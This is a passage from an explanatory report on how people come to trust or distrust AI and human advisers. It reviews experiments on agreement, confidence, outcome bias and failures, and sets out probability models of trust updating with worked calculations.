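People don't have to count all agreements equally. Suppose the doctor, who is right 70 per cent of the time overall, is sure about half of the cases and right on 90 per cent of them, but unsure about the other half and right on only 50 per cent. As the table shows, the better AI would agree with the doctor 24 points more often on the sure cases and no more often on the unsure ones. The doctor could therefore learn more by counting only the cases they were sure about.

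Confidence also matters when judging a single recommendation. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and the doctor is right 90 per cent of the time on a certain kind of case. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 26 of every 100 such cases. The doctor will be right on 18 of these and the AI on eight, so the doctor has good reason to doubt advice that conflicts with their own answer. When the doctor is only guessing, they will disagree on about 50 of every 100 cases. The AI will be right on 40 of those 50, or 80 per cent, so disagreement gives the doctor no reason to trust the advice less than usual.

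Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. They propose that people without feedback use their own confidence to learn about an adviser. The more certain a user feels, the more trust they will lose in an adviser who disagrees.

They tested whether people can learn about advisers in this way. In their first experiment, 46 participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, judged which contained more, and indicated how sure they were. One of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others received no feedback on individual trials.

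Participants overall rated the accurate advisers as more competent, and this effect did not differ significantly between those with and without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn how good an adviser is without feedback. But when the group without feedback was analysed alone, the effect of the advisers' accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

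Learning might be slow because the formula predicts similar rates of agreement for accurate and inaccurate advisers. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants would be right about 71 per cent of the time. An accurate adviser should then agree with the participant's first answer on about 62 of their 100 encounters, and an inaccurate one on about 54. If participants only counted agreements, roughly one in ten would find by chance that a given inaccurate adviser agreed with them more often than a given accurate one. Participants who gave more weight to their confident answers could do better.

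The advisers in this experiment resembled people rather than machines, but Lu and Yin found that confidence also affects reliance on AI. In their third experiment, they varied how confident people were likely to be on the tasks where the AI agreed with them and on those where it disagreed. Disagreement on tasks where people felt confident reduced reliance if the AI's agreements were also mostly on such tasks, but made no difference if the agreements were mostly on tasks where people felt unsure. People therefore didn't simply count every such disagreement against the AI.

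### Errors that the user and the AI share

In the arithmetic so far, we assumed that the user and the AI make independent errors. But both may misread the same ambiguous symptom or hold the same mistaken belief.

Shared errors raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose a user is right on a proportion *h* of cases, an AI is right on a proportion *a*, and both are wrong on a proportion *s*. When there are two options, they agree on a proportion *h* + *a* − 1 + 2*s* of cases. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58 per cent of cases. Agreement would be only 40 per cent if they were never wrong on the same case, and 100 per cent if they were always wrong on the same cases.

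Lu and Yin used this fact to vary agreement while keeping accuracy constant. In the first phase of their first experiment, the majority answer was right on 14 of the 20 tasks and wrong on six. The three versions of the AI differed in how many of those six errors they shared:

| Version of the AI | Tasks on which it was right | Majority errors it shared | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
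| Low agreement | 14 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 40% |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 3 of 6 | 70% |
| High agreement | 14 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 100% |

The low-agreement AI was right on all six tasks where most people were confidently wrong, yet people later relied on it least. The high-agreement AI made the same mistake as most people on all six tasks and gained the most trust. Lu and Yin warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may rely too much on an AI that shares them and too little on one that would compensate for them.

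Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't solve this problem, because people were confident about these errors. The strategy works only if people are more often right when they feel sure. When a widespread misconception makes people confident, the strategy gives the most weight to the most misleading agreements.

Pescetelli and Yeung ran two further experiments on the same problem, in which the advice depended on the participant's first answer. Without feedback, participants' trust was distorted in ways that the agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts, and differently from that of participants with feedback. The researchers also simulated groups of people who learn whom to trust in this way. The simulated people could form lasting clusters with shared biases, in which each member's agreement made the others seem reliable.

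Even a little information about accuracy can change which evidence people use. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 participants worked through the same first phase, but with an AI that agreed with the majority on either 50 or 80 per cent of the tasks and was right on either 50 or 80 per cent. Between the phases, participants learned the AI's overall accuracy but not which individual predictions had been right. Their reliance on the AI afterwards depended mostly on the accuracy figure, and agreement no longer had a significant effect. Lu and Yin also warn that people who go only by an overall accuracy figure may ignore useful evidence in their own agreements and disagreements with the AI.

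## Judging the adviser by how the task turned out

Users who can't check a recommendation can often still see how the task ended. In the scan example, the doctor may never learn whether the AI overlooked something in the notes, but will probably hear if the patient gets worse. Results can be legitimate evidence about an adviser, but people also give weight to results that reveal nothing about the quality of the decision, which is called outcome bias. The classic experiments on this bias concern decisions that people made without machines.

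### The same decision with different results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another it fails and the man dies. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable).

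Each participant read both versions, spaced well apart. On average, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. They rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9 per cent. The ratings were equal in the rest, partly because many participants remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

If an observer doesn't know the odds, a patient's death might suggest that the surgeon ignored a high risk. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving participants the odds and telling them that the decision-maker knew nothing more than they did. They also asked eight participants whether results should count. Seven said no but still rated the successful decisions higher.

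Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The differences between success and failure were 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the original experiment. The two experiments' figures aren't strictly comparable, because participants in the original saw both versions and could remember their earlier answers.

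Most of the online participants thought the result should count. Their answers, given after they had rated the decision, averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 said it shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure. Neither experiment included a version without a result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

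Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments measured something closer to trust in an adviser. Its 29 participants read about a patient who can't decide on a treatment and asks a physician for advice. Other hospital staff carry out the treatment, so the physician's skill as a surgeon can't affect the result. Participants predicted how competent the physician would be at future decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their predictions were 3.4 points higher after good results, even though the researchers had excluded the predictions of anyone who thought results should count. The effect was small, and in 62 per cent of pairs participants gave the same prediction after the good result as after the bad one. Some of those who defended using the result believed that certain doctors are consistently lucky.

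Outcome bias also affects how people judge decisions that an algorithm has made. In an experiment reported in *Ain’t blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one person (the principal) delegates a risky investment to another (the agent), who can decide independently or use an algorithm. The principal then rewards or penalises the agent, either before or after learning how the investment performed. The result strongly influenced principals' evaluations, both when the agent had made the decision and when the algorithm had. However, agents used the algorithm just as much and took similar risks whether or not the principal would know the result when rewarding or penalising them.

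The principals were evaluating a person who had chosen to use an algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust the algorithm itself gained or lost.

### Trust after each of 40 recommendations

Yang and colleagues measured trust in the machine directly. In their memory test, participants rated their trust in the aid after each trial, once they had learned whether their final choice was correct. The first answer, the advice and the final answer could each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns:

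| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Participants who showed the pattern | Average trust update (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 (4.2) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Not analysed |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 (1.7) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 (1.3) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 (4.6) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 (4.4) |
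| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | Not analysed |
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 (1.0) |

Two of the patterns hardly ever occurred, because they require a participant to abandon an answer the aid has just agreed with. Yang and colleagues left out these patterns and combined the three reliability groups for the rest of the analysis.

To estimate the effect of the result, they compared patterns that differ only in whether the final answer was right. When participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. The 1.3-point difference is statistically significant and equals 0.36 standard deviations. When participants were wrong at first and the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if the final answer was right and by 1.6 if it was wrong, which is not a statistically significant difference.

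The aid's correctness affected trust much more than the result did. When the participant's first and final answers were both wrong, trust fell by 4.2 points after wrong advice and rose by 1.6 after right advice, a difference of 5.8 points. When both answers were right, trust fell by 3.7 points after wrong advice and rose by 1.2 after right advice, a difference of 4.9. The result had a detectable effect in only one comparison, and even there it was only about a quarter as large as the effect of the aid's correctness.

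Participants who ignored correct advice saw a message that their final answer was wrong, yet their trust in the aid rose. Those who overruled wrong advice saw that they had succeeded, and their trust fell. If they had judged the aid only by whether the task succeeded, their trust would have moved the other way in both cases. Participants must have worked out from the message whether the aid had been right. The result then influenced how much trust they lost when the aid was wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive an error that doesn't harm the task.

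### A bad result or a misleading recommendation?

The design leaves open another explanation for this apparent forgiveness. Participants chose between two pictures, so they answered correctly whenever they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, and wrongly otherwise. Once we know whether the aid was right, all we learn from the participant's final answer is whether they followed the advice.

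The extra loss of 1.3 points could come from the bad result or from being misled. Participants who lost 5.0 points had picked the right picture, then given it up because of the aid. They had reason to be annoyed with it, and perhaps to conclude that it could harm them. Those who lost 3.7 points had seen the same kind of mistake without acting on it.

Participants also chose when to follow the aid. They may have followed it on trials when their trust was unusually high and so had more room to fall. Yang and colleagues compared each participant's updates across patterns, which rules out stable differences between people as an explanation, but not differences between trials.

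Their hypothetical colonoscopy case has the same problem. One patient disregarded the system's advice to skip the examination, and doctors caught the cancer early. The other patient followed the advice. A cleaner comparison would involve two patients who both have cancer and both skip the examination on the system's advice, but an unrelated test happens to find one patient's cancer in time. The system has made the same mistake in both cases and both patients have acted on it, so any difference in their trust must come from the result.

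Experimenters can compare people who received the same advice but got different results by letting chance decide the outcome. Suppose an AI recommends one of two bets with known odds, the user takes it, and a random draw determines whether the user wins. The winners and losers have followed the same advice, so if the winners trust the AI more, they are responding to luck.

Baron and Hershey used gambles like this with human decision-makers. In one experiment, 40 participants rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30, knowing that a fair roulette wheel determined the results. In one case, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. Participants rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across all the gambles, winning raised ratings by 9.9 points.

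Participants were influenced even by the result of the option the man didn't choose. When he took the certain $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. On average, these forgone results changed ratings by 5.0 points. The same may happen when someone rejects an AI's investment advice and then watches the price of the investment they didn't buy.

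Baron and Hershey's last experiment tested whether luck affects people's willingness to let someone else decide again. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card would win nothing. One deck was half red and half black, while the other contained an unknown mixture. The other student drew from one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times.

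Before and after learning this, participants said whether they would let the other student make two more choices, at prices ranging from receiving $5 for agreeing to paying $5 for it. Their answers changed as follows:

| First deck | Results | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mixture | Two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Unknown mixture | Two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |
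| Half red, half black | Two wins | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Half red, half black | Two losses | 2 | 8 | 16 |

When the student began with the unknown deck, participants who went by the result favoured the worse decision-maker. A red card from that deck is evidence that it contains many red cards, so a student who won had good reason to stay with it, while one who lost by drawing a black card had good reason to switch. Both switched, so the loser made the more sensible second choice, but participants became less willing to let the loser decide.

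This is better evidence than the memory test that luck affects trust, because nobody misled the participants and they did nothing to cause the result. But the choices were hypothetical, the decision-maker was a person, and more than half of the participants didn't change their answers. Aiyer and colleagues also cite König-Kersting and colleagues (2021), who found that the results of risky investments affected people's trust in financial agents even when chance determined those results.

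### Comparing the aid with oneself

Yang and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which people judge one thing differently because of something else they saw before it or beside it. For example, interviewers rate a job candidate partly by how good the previous candidates were. Yang and colleagues expected participants to compare the aid's advice with their own first answer, so that right advice would raise trust more when the participant had been wrong, and wrong advice would lower trust more when the participant had been right.

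The results support the prediction about right advice. On trials that ended with the right answer, right advice raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant's first answer was wrong and by 1.2 if it was right, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The evidence on wrong advice is weaker. On trials that ended with the wrong answer, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant's first answer was right and by 4.2 if it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

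Yang and colleagues treat this effect as a bias, but it may be partly reasonable. If trust is the belief that an adviser will help, an aid deserves more credit for correcting a participant's mistake than for repeating a right answer, because only the correction improves the result. Similarly, an aid that leads someone to give up a right answer does damage, while one that makes the same mistake they did leaves them no worse off than if they had worked alone.

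Lu and Yin found that people who get no feedback tend to trust an AI more when it agrees with them. Participants in the memory test did get feedback, and they trusted the AI more after correct advice that contradicted their first answer than after correct advice that matched it. Agreement apparently matters less when people can find out whether the advice was right.

The contrast effect makes another of Yang and colleagues' explanations less convincing. They had expected right advice to earn more trust when the task ended well, and they suggest that self-serving bias could explain why it didn't. People with this bias take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances. A participant who succeeds by following right advice after a wrong first answer might therefore give the aid too little credit. Yet these trials produced the largest gains in trust of any pattern. Yang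 and colleagues also didn't ask participants whom they credited, so they could not test the explanation directly.

A simpler reason may be that participants who reject correct advice and fail learn that they should have listened, which could raise their trust in the aid about as much as a success would. The gains in trust were also small, so any difference between them would be hard to detect.

### Why failures count for more

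In the matched comparisons, a mistake by the aid changed trust more than a right recommendation did. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance with machines that rarely failed. Yang and colleagues describe one by Lee and Moray (1992), in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 50 trials and a pump failed on two of them. Trust rose slowly while the plant worked and dropped sharply at each fault. Manzey and colleagues (2012) observed a similar drop after one or two failures among 20 successes. The rarity of failures may not fully explain their larger effect, because the effect also appeared in the memory test with the least reliable aid, which failed on 12 of 40 trials.

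A failure lowers trust in an aid more than a success raises it. Yang and colleagues have described this imbalance as a negativity bias, but even a user who simply kept a tally would show it. Suppose an aid has been right on eight of its first ten trials, and the user estimates its accuracy at 80 per cent. If it is right on the next trial, the estimate rises by about two points, to nine out of 11, or about 82 per cent. If it is wrong, the estimate falls by about seven points, to eight out of 11, or about 73 per cent.

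In general, if the aid has been right on a proportion *m* of *n* trials, one more success raises the estimate by (1 − *m*) ÷ (*n* + 1), and one more failure lowers it by *m* ÷ (*n* + 1). A failure therefore has *m* ÷ (1 − *m*) times as much effect as a success:

| Accuracy so far | Effect of a failure compared with a success |
|---|---|
| 50% | The same |
| 70% | 2.3 times as large |
| 80% | 4 times as large |
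| 90% | 9 times as large |

In the memory test, failures had roughly three times as much effect as successes. We would expect this from a careful tally of an aid that is right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, so it doesn't prove that people are unreasonably harsh about mistakes.

The tally implies that failures should stand out much more with the 90 per cent aid than with the 70 per cent one, but Yang and colleagues detected no effect of reliability on how much participants changed their trust. Participants may have reacted similarly to each mistake whatever the aid's record, or the experiment, with 75 people divided among three groups, may have been too small to detect the difference.

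### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

If users judged an adviser only by the result, two equally bad results should leave them with similar opinions of it. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska had 212 participants imagine three decisions that ended badly: buying plane tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The advice came from an AI algorithm for some participants and a human expert for others.

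Some participants read that they had followed advice that turned out to be wrong. In the plane ticket story, the adviser recommended waiting, and the price went up. Others read that they had rejected advice that turned out to be right. In their version, they bought the tickets immediately, and the price fell. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to take the same source's advice again.

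People evidently consider more than whether they succeeded. Willingness averaged 1.95 after they followed wrong advice and 3.75 after they rejected right advice, although the decision ended badly in both cases. Similarly, in the memory test, trust fell by 5.0 points when participants gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice and rose by 1.6 when they rejected right advice, even though they failed the task both times.

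However, the advice was wrong whenever the person in the story followed it and right whenever they rejected it. Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the advice's accuracy from the effect of following it. Participants might have avoided a source because it was wrong or because acting on its advice had cost them money. The researchers also didn't measure willingness before the stories, so they could compare groups but not observe how anyone's opinion changed.

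They also measured regret, which people feel about their own choices, and disappointment, which they feel about circumstances. Regret averaged about 4 out of 5 whether participants had followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. If these ratings are accurate, people can blame themselves equally in the two situations and still hold very different views of the adviser. But each emotion score combined two questions whose answers were only weakly consistent, so the scores are not very reliable.

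Participants were somewhat more willing to return to the human expert than to the AI (3.00 against 2.71). But after they had followed wrong advice, the difference was small and not statistically significant (2.04 against 1.86). The study therefore provides no good evidence that people punish an AI more than a human for the same mistake.

### Judging a source by its record alone

In a much larger experiment, participants saw only a record of successes and failures, with no recommendations to check. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

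Everyone got the same sequences, but the researchers attributed them to different sources. They told one group that an AI model had predicted the prices of financial assets, and another that a person had. For these groups, a success was a correct prediction, so the source's accuracy and the result were the same thing. They told a third group that the sequences came from rolls of a die, where success meant beating an unknown threshold that stayed the same throughout.

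Herold and colleagues compared sequences made up mostly of successes with the same sequences with every success and failure swapped. People counted on another success more often after the mostly successful sequences, by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the die. The difference between the human and the AI was not significant in a simple comparison of these averages, but it was in a regression that used every individual decision. If people do respond more strongly to a human's record than to an AI's, the difference is small.

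A mostly successful record was also informative about the die, because it suggested that the threshold was low, but people gave the die's record about half as much weight. They also counted on another success 14 percentage points less often when the die's successes came late in the sequence than when they came early, as if a run of good rolls had to end. The order of a fair die's past rolls does not affect the next roll. In the simple averages, order had almost no effect on how often people counted on the AI or the human to succeed.

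Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a mechanical device. For advice, the results suggest that a short run of successes will raise people's expectations of an AI nearly as much as their expectations of a person. The experiment does not show whether people would be right to expect more, because the researchers did not assess how accurate participants' inferences were.

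After the 24 sequences, participants learned how many of their own answers had been right and chose whether an AI or a human would supply one more sequence. Their scores depended heavily on luck. Most of the sequences had occurred more than once when the researchers collected them, followed sometimes by a success and sometimes by a failure, so the researchers could randomly assign people to a version in which the most common answers were right or one in which they were wrong. In the AI and human groups, participants averaged about 16 right answers in the favourable version and eight in the unfavourable one.

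Among people who had seen the AI's record, 65 per cent chose the AI again in the favourable version and 47 per cent in the unfavourable one. Among those who had seen the human's record, 25 and 12 per cent stayed with the human, so most switched to the AI in both versions. The researchers had planned to test whether the effect of good and bad scores differed between the two groups, and it did not differ significantly.

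These figures suggest that people are more likely to stay with a source after they have been lucky with it. However, the overall effect of the favourable version was statistically significant only in an analysis that Herold and colleagues had not planned. It was no longer significant when they controlled for each participant's score, but the score depends largely on the version, so this is a poor test of whether luck matters. Participants might also have chosen a source because they found it easy to predict, whether or not they thought it was usually right.

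## How the two judgements combine into one level of trust

A doctor may check the AI's recommendation and also learn what happened to the patient, but begins the next case with a single level of trust in the AI. Probability theory shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence into the best estimate of the AI's accuracy. People may not update their trust this way, and researchers have fitted several models to find out how they do.

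### What a rational user would learn

Suppose the doctor's belief about the AI's accuracy is a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers determine its shape. Beta(8, 2) is roughly the belief of a doctor who has seen eight correct recommendations and two wrong ones, and its mean is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80. Each new correct recommendation adds one to the first number, and each wrong one adds one to the second.

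If the doctor discovers that the next recommendation is wrong, the belief becomes Beta(8, 3) and its mean falls to 0.727, just as in a simple tally. The patient's result does not change this figure, because the AI's accuracy affects patients only through how often the advice is right. Once the doctor knows that this advice was wrong, whether the patient recovered adds no information about accuracy.

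Results do matter when the doctor can't tell whether the advice was right. Suppose that patients do well 90 per cent of the time when the doctor follows right advice, and 30 per cent of the time when the doctor follows wrong advice. Out of 100 patients, the doctor expects 80 to get right advice, of whom 72 will do well, and 20 to get wrong advice, of whom six will do well. So 72 of the 78 good results, or 92 per cent, follow right advice. After one good result, the doctor's estimate is an average of the two possibilities:

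0.92 × 0.818 + 0.08 × 0.727 = 0.811

Here 0.818 is the mean if the advice was right (9 ÷ 11). Only eight of the 22 bad results follow right advice, so the same calculation gives 0.760 after a bad result.

| What the doctor finds out | Estimated accuracy (0.800 before) |
|---|---|
| The advice was right, whatever the result | 0.818 |
| The advice was wrong, whatever the result | 0.727 |
| Only that the result was good | 0.811 |
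| Only that the result was bad | 0.760 |

A bad result lowers the estimate about half as much as a proven mistake. How far the estimate should fall depends on how strongly the advice affects results. If patients did well 80 per cent of the time even after wrong advice, a bad result would lower the estimate only to 0.788, because most bad results would follow right advice. The doctor needs some idea of these percentages to do the calculation, and is unlikely to be given them in practice.

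Most checks give the user some evidence about whether the advice was right, but not certainty. Suppose the doctor rereads the notes and concludes that the advice was wrong, but the doctor recognises only 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and mistakenly condemns 20 per cent of right ones. Since the AI is usually right, the chance that this recommendation was wrong is only 50 per cent, and the estimate of the AI's accuracy falls to 0.773. If the patient then does well, the doctor has reason to doubt the check, and the estimate rises to 0.795. If the patient does badly, it falls further, to 0.739. A user who is unsure of their own check should therefore take the result into account, and doing so isn't outcome bias.

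Trust covers more than accuracy, which is another legitimate reason to consider results. An adviser whose mistakes rarely hurt anyone is more helpful than an equally accurate one whose mistakes are disastrous. A doctor who doesn't know how harmful the AI's errors tend to be can learn about that from each result, even when the AI was clearly wrong. That would change the doctor's view of how useful the AI is without changing the estimate of how often it is right.

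### A rule with two weights

A simpler rule shows what happens when people use both kinds of evidence without doing these calculations. It is an illustration rather than a finding:

new trust = *T* + *p*(*c* − *T*) + *q*(*r* − *T*)

*T* is the user's trust before the decision, from 0 to 1. *c* is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* is 1 if the result was good and 0 if it was bad. The weights *p* and *q* set how far trust moves towards *c* and *r* respectively, so *p* measures process-based evaluation and *q* outcome-based evaluation.

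Suppose trust is 0.80, *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.05. Wrong advice lowers trust by 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. If the result is good, it adds back 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which leaves trust at 0.73. If the result is bad, it takes off another 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, which leaves trust at 0.68. The four possible cases are:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Wrong advice | 0.73 | 0.68 |

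With these weights, a trust of 0.80 falls after right advice if the patient does badly, even though the user gives the advice twice as much weight as the result. At that level of trust, right advice is only slightly better than the user expected, while a bad result is much worse. If trust started below about 0.67, the same combination would raise it.

The effect of the result on a single decision is small, but it doesn't cancel out over many decisions. Consider an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time in a task that ends well 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because most patients with headaches recover whatever the doctor does. Trust stops rising or falling on average when the two pulls balance:

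*T* = (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.70

So the user ends up trusting the adviser about ten points more than its accuracy justifies. If *p* fell by half, perhaps because a heavy workload made checking harder, trust would settle at 0.75 instead. Halving both weights would leave it at 0.70, because only their ratio affects where trust settles. The size of the weights determines how quickly trust reaches that level. With the original weights, it covers half the remaining distance in about four decisions, and with the smaller *p* it takes between six and seven.

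A rational user's trust wouldn't drift upwards like this. When correctness is known, the Beta calculation is the same as the two-weight rule with *q* = 0 and *p* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases so far, including the new one. For the doctor with a record of ten, *p* is 1/11. When correctness is hidden, the rational user compares the result with how often tasks usually end well. In the scan example, the doctor expected 78 per cent of patients to do well, so one good result was barely informative. The two-weight rule instead compares the result with trust in the adviser, so the adviser gets some of the credit for an easy task. A user who compared each result with the usual 90 per cent would end up with trust of 0.60, however large *q* was.

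The effects that Yang and colleagues measured in the memory test suggest weights of about 0.05 for *p* and 0.01 for *q*. Trust in the adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time would then settle at 0.65. These are rough values from one task, where participants always learned whether the aid had been right. People who can't find that out may rely on results much more.

### Counting successes and failures

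*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) adapts the Beta calculation to model how people's trust changes. Each person's trust is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the predicted rating is its mean, α ÷ (α + β). Each success by the machine adds *w*ˢ to α, and each failure adds *w*ᶠ to β. An ideal counter would add one in both cases, but Guo and Yang let both amounts, and the starting values of α and β, vary from person to person.

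They designed the model to match three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on what it was a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilises with experience. It stabilises in the model because α + β keeps growing, so each new success or failure is a smaller share of the total. If the machine succeeds on a proportion *R* of tasks, trust eventually settles at:

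*Rw*ˢ ÷ (*Rw*ˢ + (1 − *R*)*w*ᶠ)

Trust settles at the machine's reliability only if the user gives successes and failures equal weight. If the user gives failures twice the weight of successes, trust in a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time will settle at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67, and more experience will not correct it.

A plain tally produces an imbalance even when *w*ˢ and *w*ᶠ are equal, so the model can separate that imbalance from undue harshness about mistakes. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to data, *w*ᶠ was generally larger than *w*ˢ. Most people therefore seem to have penalised failures more than a tally would.

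The final ratings in the memory test also suggest that participants gave failures more weight than successes, between 1.4 and 2 times as much under the model. This estimate assumes that trust had settled after 40 trials and that a rating of 74 means a belief in 74 per cent accuracy, and neither is certain.

Guo and Yang used data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each person steered four drones with a joystick while looking for threats in their images, and could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

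To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings using parameter values typical of the other 38 people, along with the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. The model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The error rose to 0.085 when the later ratings came only every 25 trials and fell to 0.059 when they came every two. Starting with 40 ratings instead of ten made less difference, reducing the error to 0.068.

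One of the earlier models came from Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation experiment. As Yang and colleagues describe it, that model predicted trust from its previous level, the plant's output and the occurrence of pump faults. It had separate terms for how the task was going and whether the machine had failed, much like the two weights above. For a fair comparison, Guo and Yang gave all three models only the record of the machine's successes and failures. The comparison therefore favours their way of updating trust from that record, but doesn't show whether adding the task's result would improve the predictions.

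Their own model has no separate term for the result. In their example, an elderly person's home robot reminds them of a medical appointment, but when they get to the surgery they find that the doctor has moved it and the robot failed to record the change. The model counts the robot's mistake and the wasted journey as one failure. It would count the same failure if the person had phoned first and stayed at home, although the person might then forgive it more easily.

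The average error also does not show how much people differed. Guo and Yang grouped participants by how well the model fitted them and by how low their ratings were, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicted, "oscillators" fluctuated widely in their trust, and "disbelievers" had little trust throughout. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. The analysis does not establish that people in the first group reasoned in a Bayesian way, because a good fit to the model was one of the criteria for belonging to the group. They could have used some other method that produces a similar curve.

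The model also assumes that the machine's ability never changes. After 100 trials, a sudden series of mistakes would only slightly change the model's estimate of that ability, whereas an experienced user might reasonably conclude that something had broken.

### When the adviser gets worse and then recovers

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, tested how people respond to such a change. Their 89 participants estimated the percentages of blue and orange in a moving display. They gave a first estimate on a slider, saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate, and then saw the true answer. In the first phase, the recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. For the next 20 trials, these recommendations could be up to 10 points off, and then the original accuracy returned.

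The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. If *A* is the first estimate, *R* the recommendation and *B* the second estimate, the weight of advice is:

(*B* − *A*) ÷ (*R* − *A*)

If someone first estimates 48 per cent, sees a recommendation of 54 and changes their estimate to 51, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. Love and colleagues call this weight a behavioural measure of trust. In this report's terms, it measures reliance. The experiment therefore shows how people combine the advice with their own estimate, and only indirectly how they update their trust.

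| Phase | Average error of first estimate | Average error of recommendation | Average error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

People responded quickly to the change, but they didn't go back to relying on the advice as much as before. Part of the reason could be that their own estimates had improved and they needed less help. But their second estimates were less accurate in the last phase than in the first, so the lower reliance harmed their performance. They were also too cautious from the start. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the best weight for the accurate advice is roughly 0.95, well above the 0.57 that people gave it. For the inaccurate advice, the best weight is roughly 0.3, close to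 the weight people gave it.

The "simple averaging" in the title concerns whether people treat surprising advice differently. A user who checks recommendations might give less weight to one that is far from their own estimate, reasoning that the machine has probably made a mistake. Another might give it more weight, concluding that their own estimate was poor. A third might always move the same fraction of the distance towards the advice. Each participant made about a hundred similar judgements, which let Love and colleagues fit a model of each strategy to every person separately.

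The constant-fraction model was most often the best of the three. It fit best for 36 of the 89 participants in both phases with accurate advice, and for 77 in at least one. Nobody consistently gave distant advice less weight, and only four consistently gave it more. Still, fewer than half of the participants were consistent averagers, and the constant-fraction model would also fit someone who always ignored or always adopted the advice.

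This seems to leave little role for checking recommendations before feedback arrives. The first trial with inaccurate advice is a more direct test, because participants saw a suspicious recommendation from a source that had been reliable until then. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.034), and in a second statistical test the evidence was almost evenly balanced between a difference and no difference. The average for the whole inaccurate phase was 0.32, so most of the decline came after people had seen the correct answers. The clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues did lower their trust in wrong advice before feedback, but they could check it against written cases and medical knowledge, which are much more informative than a rough impression of a moving display.

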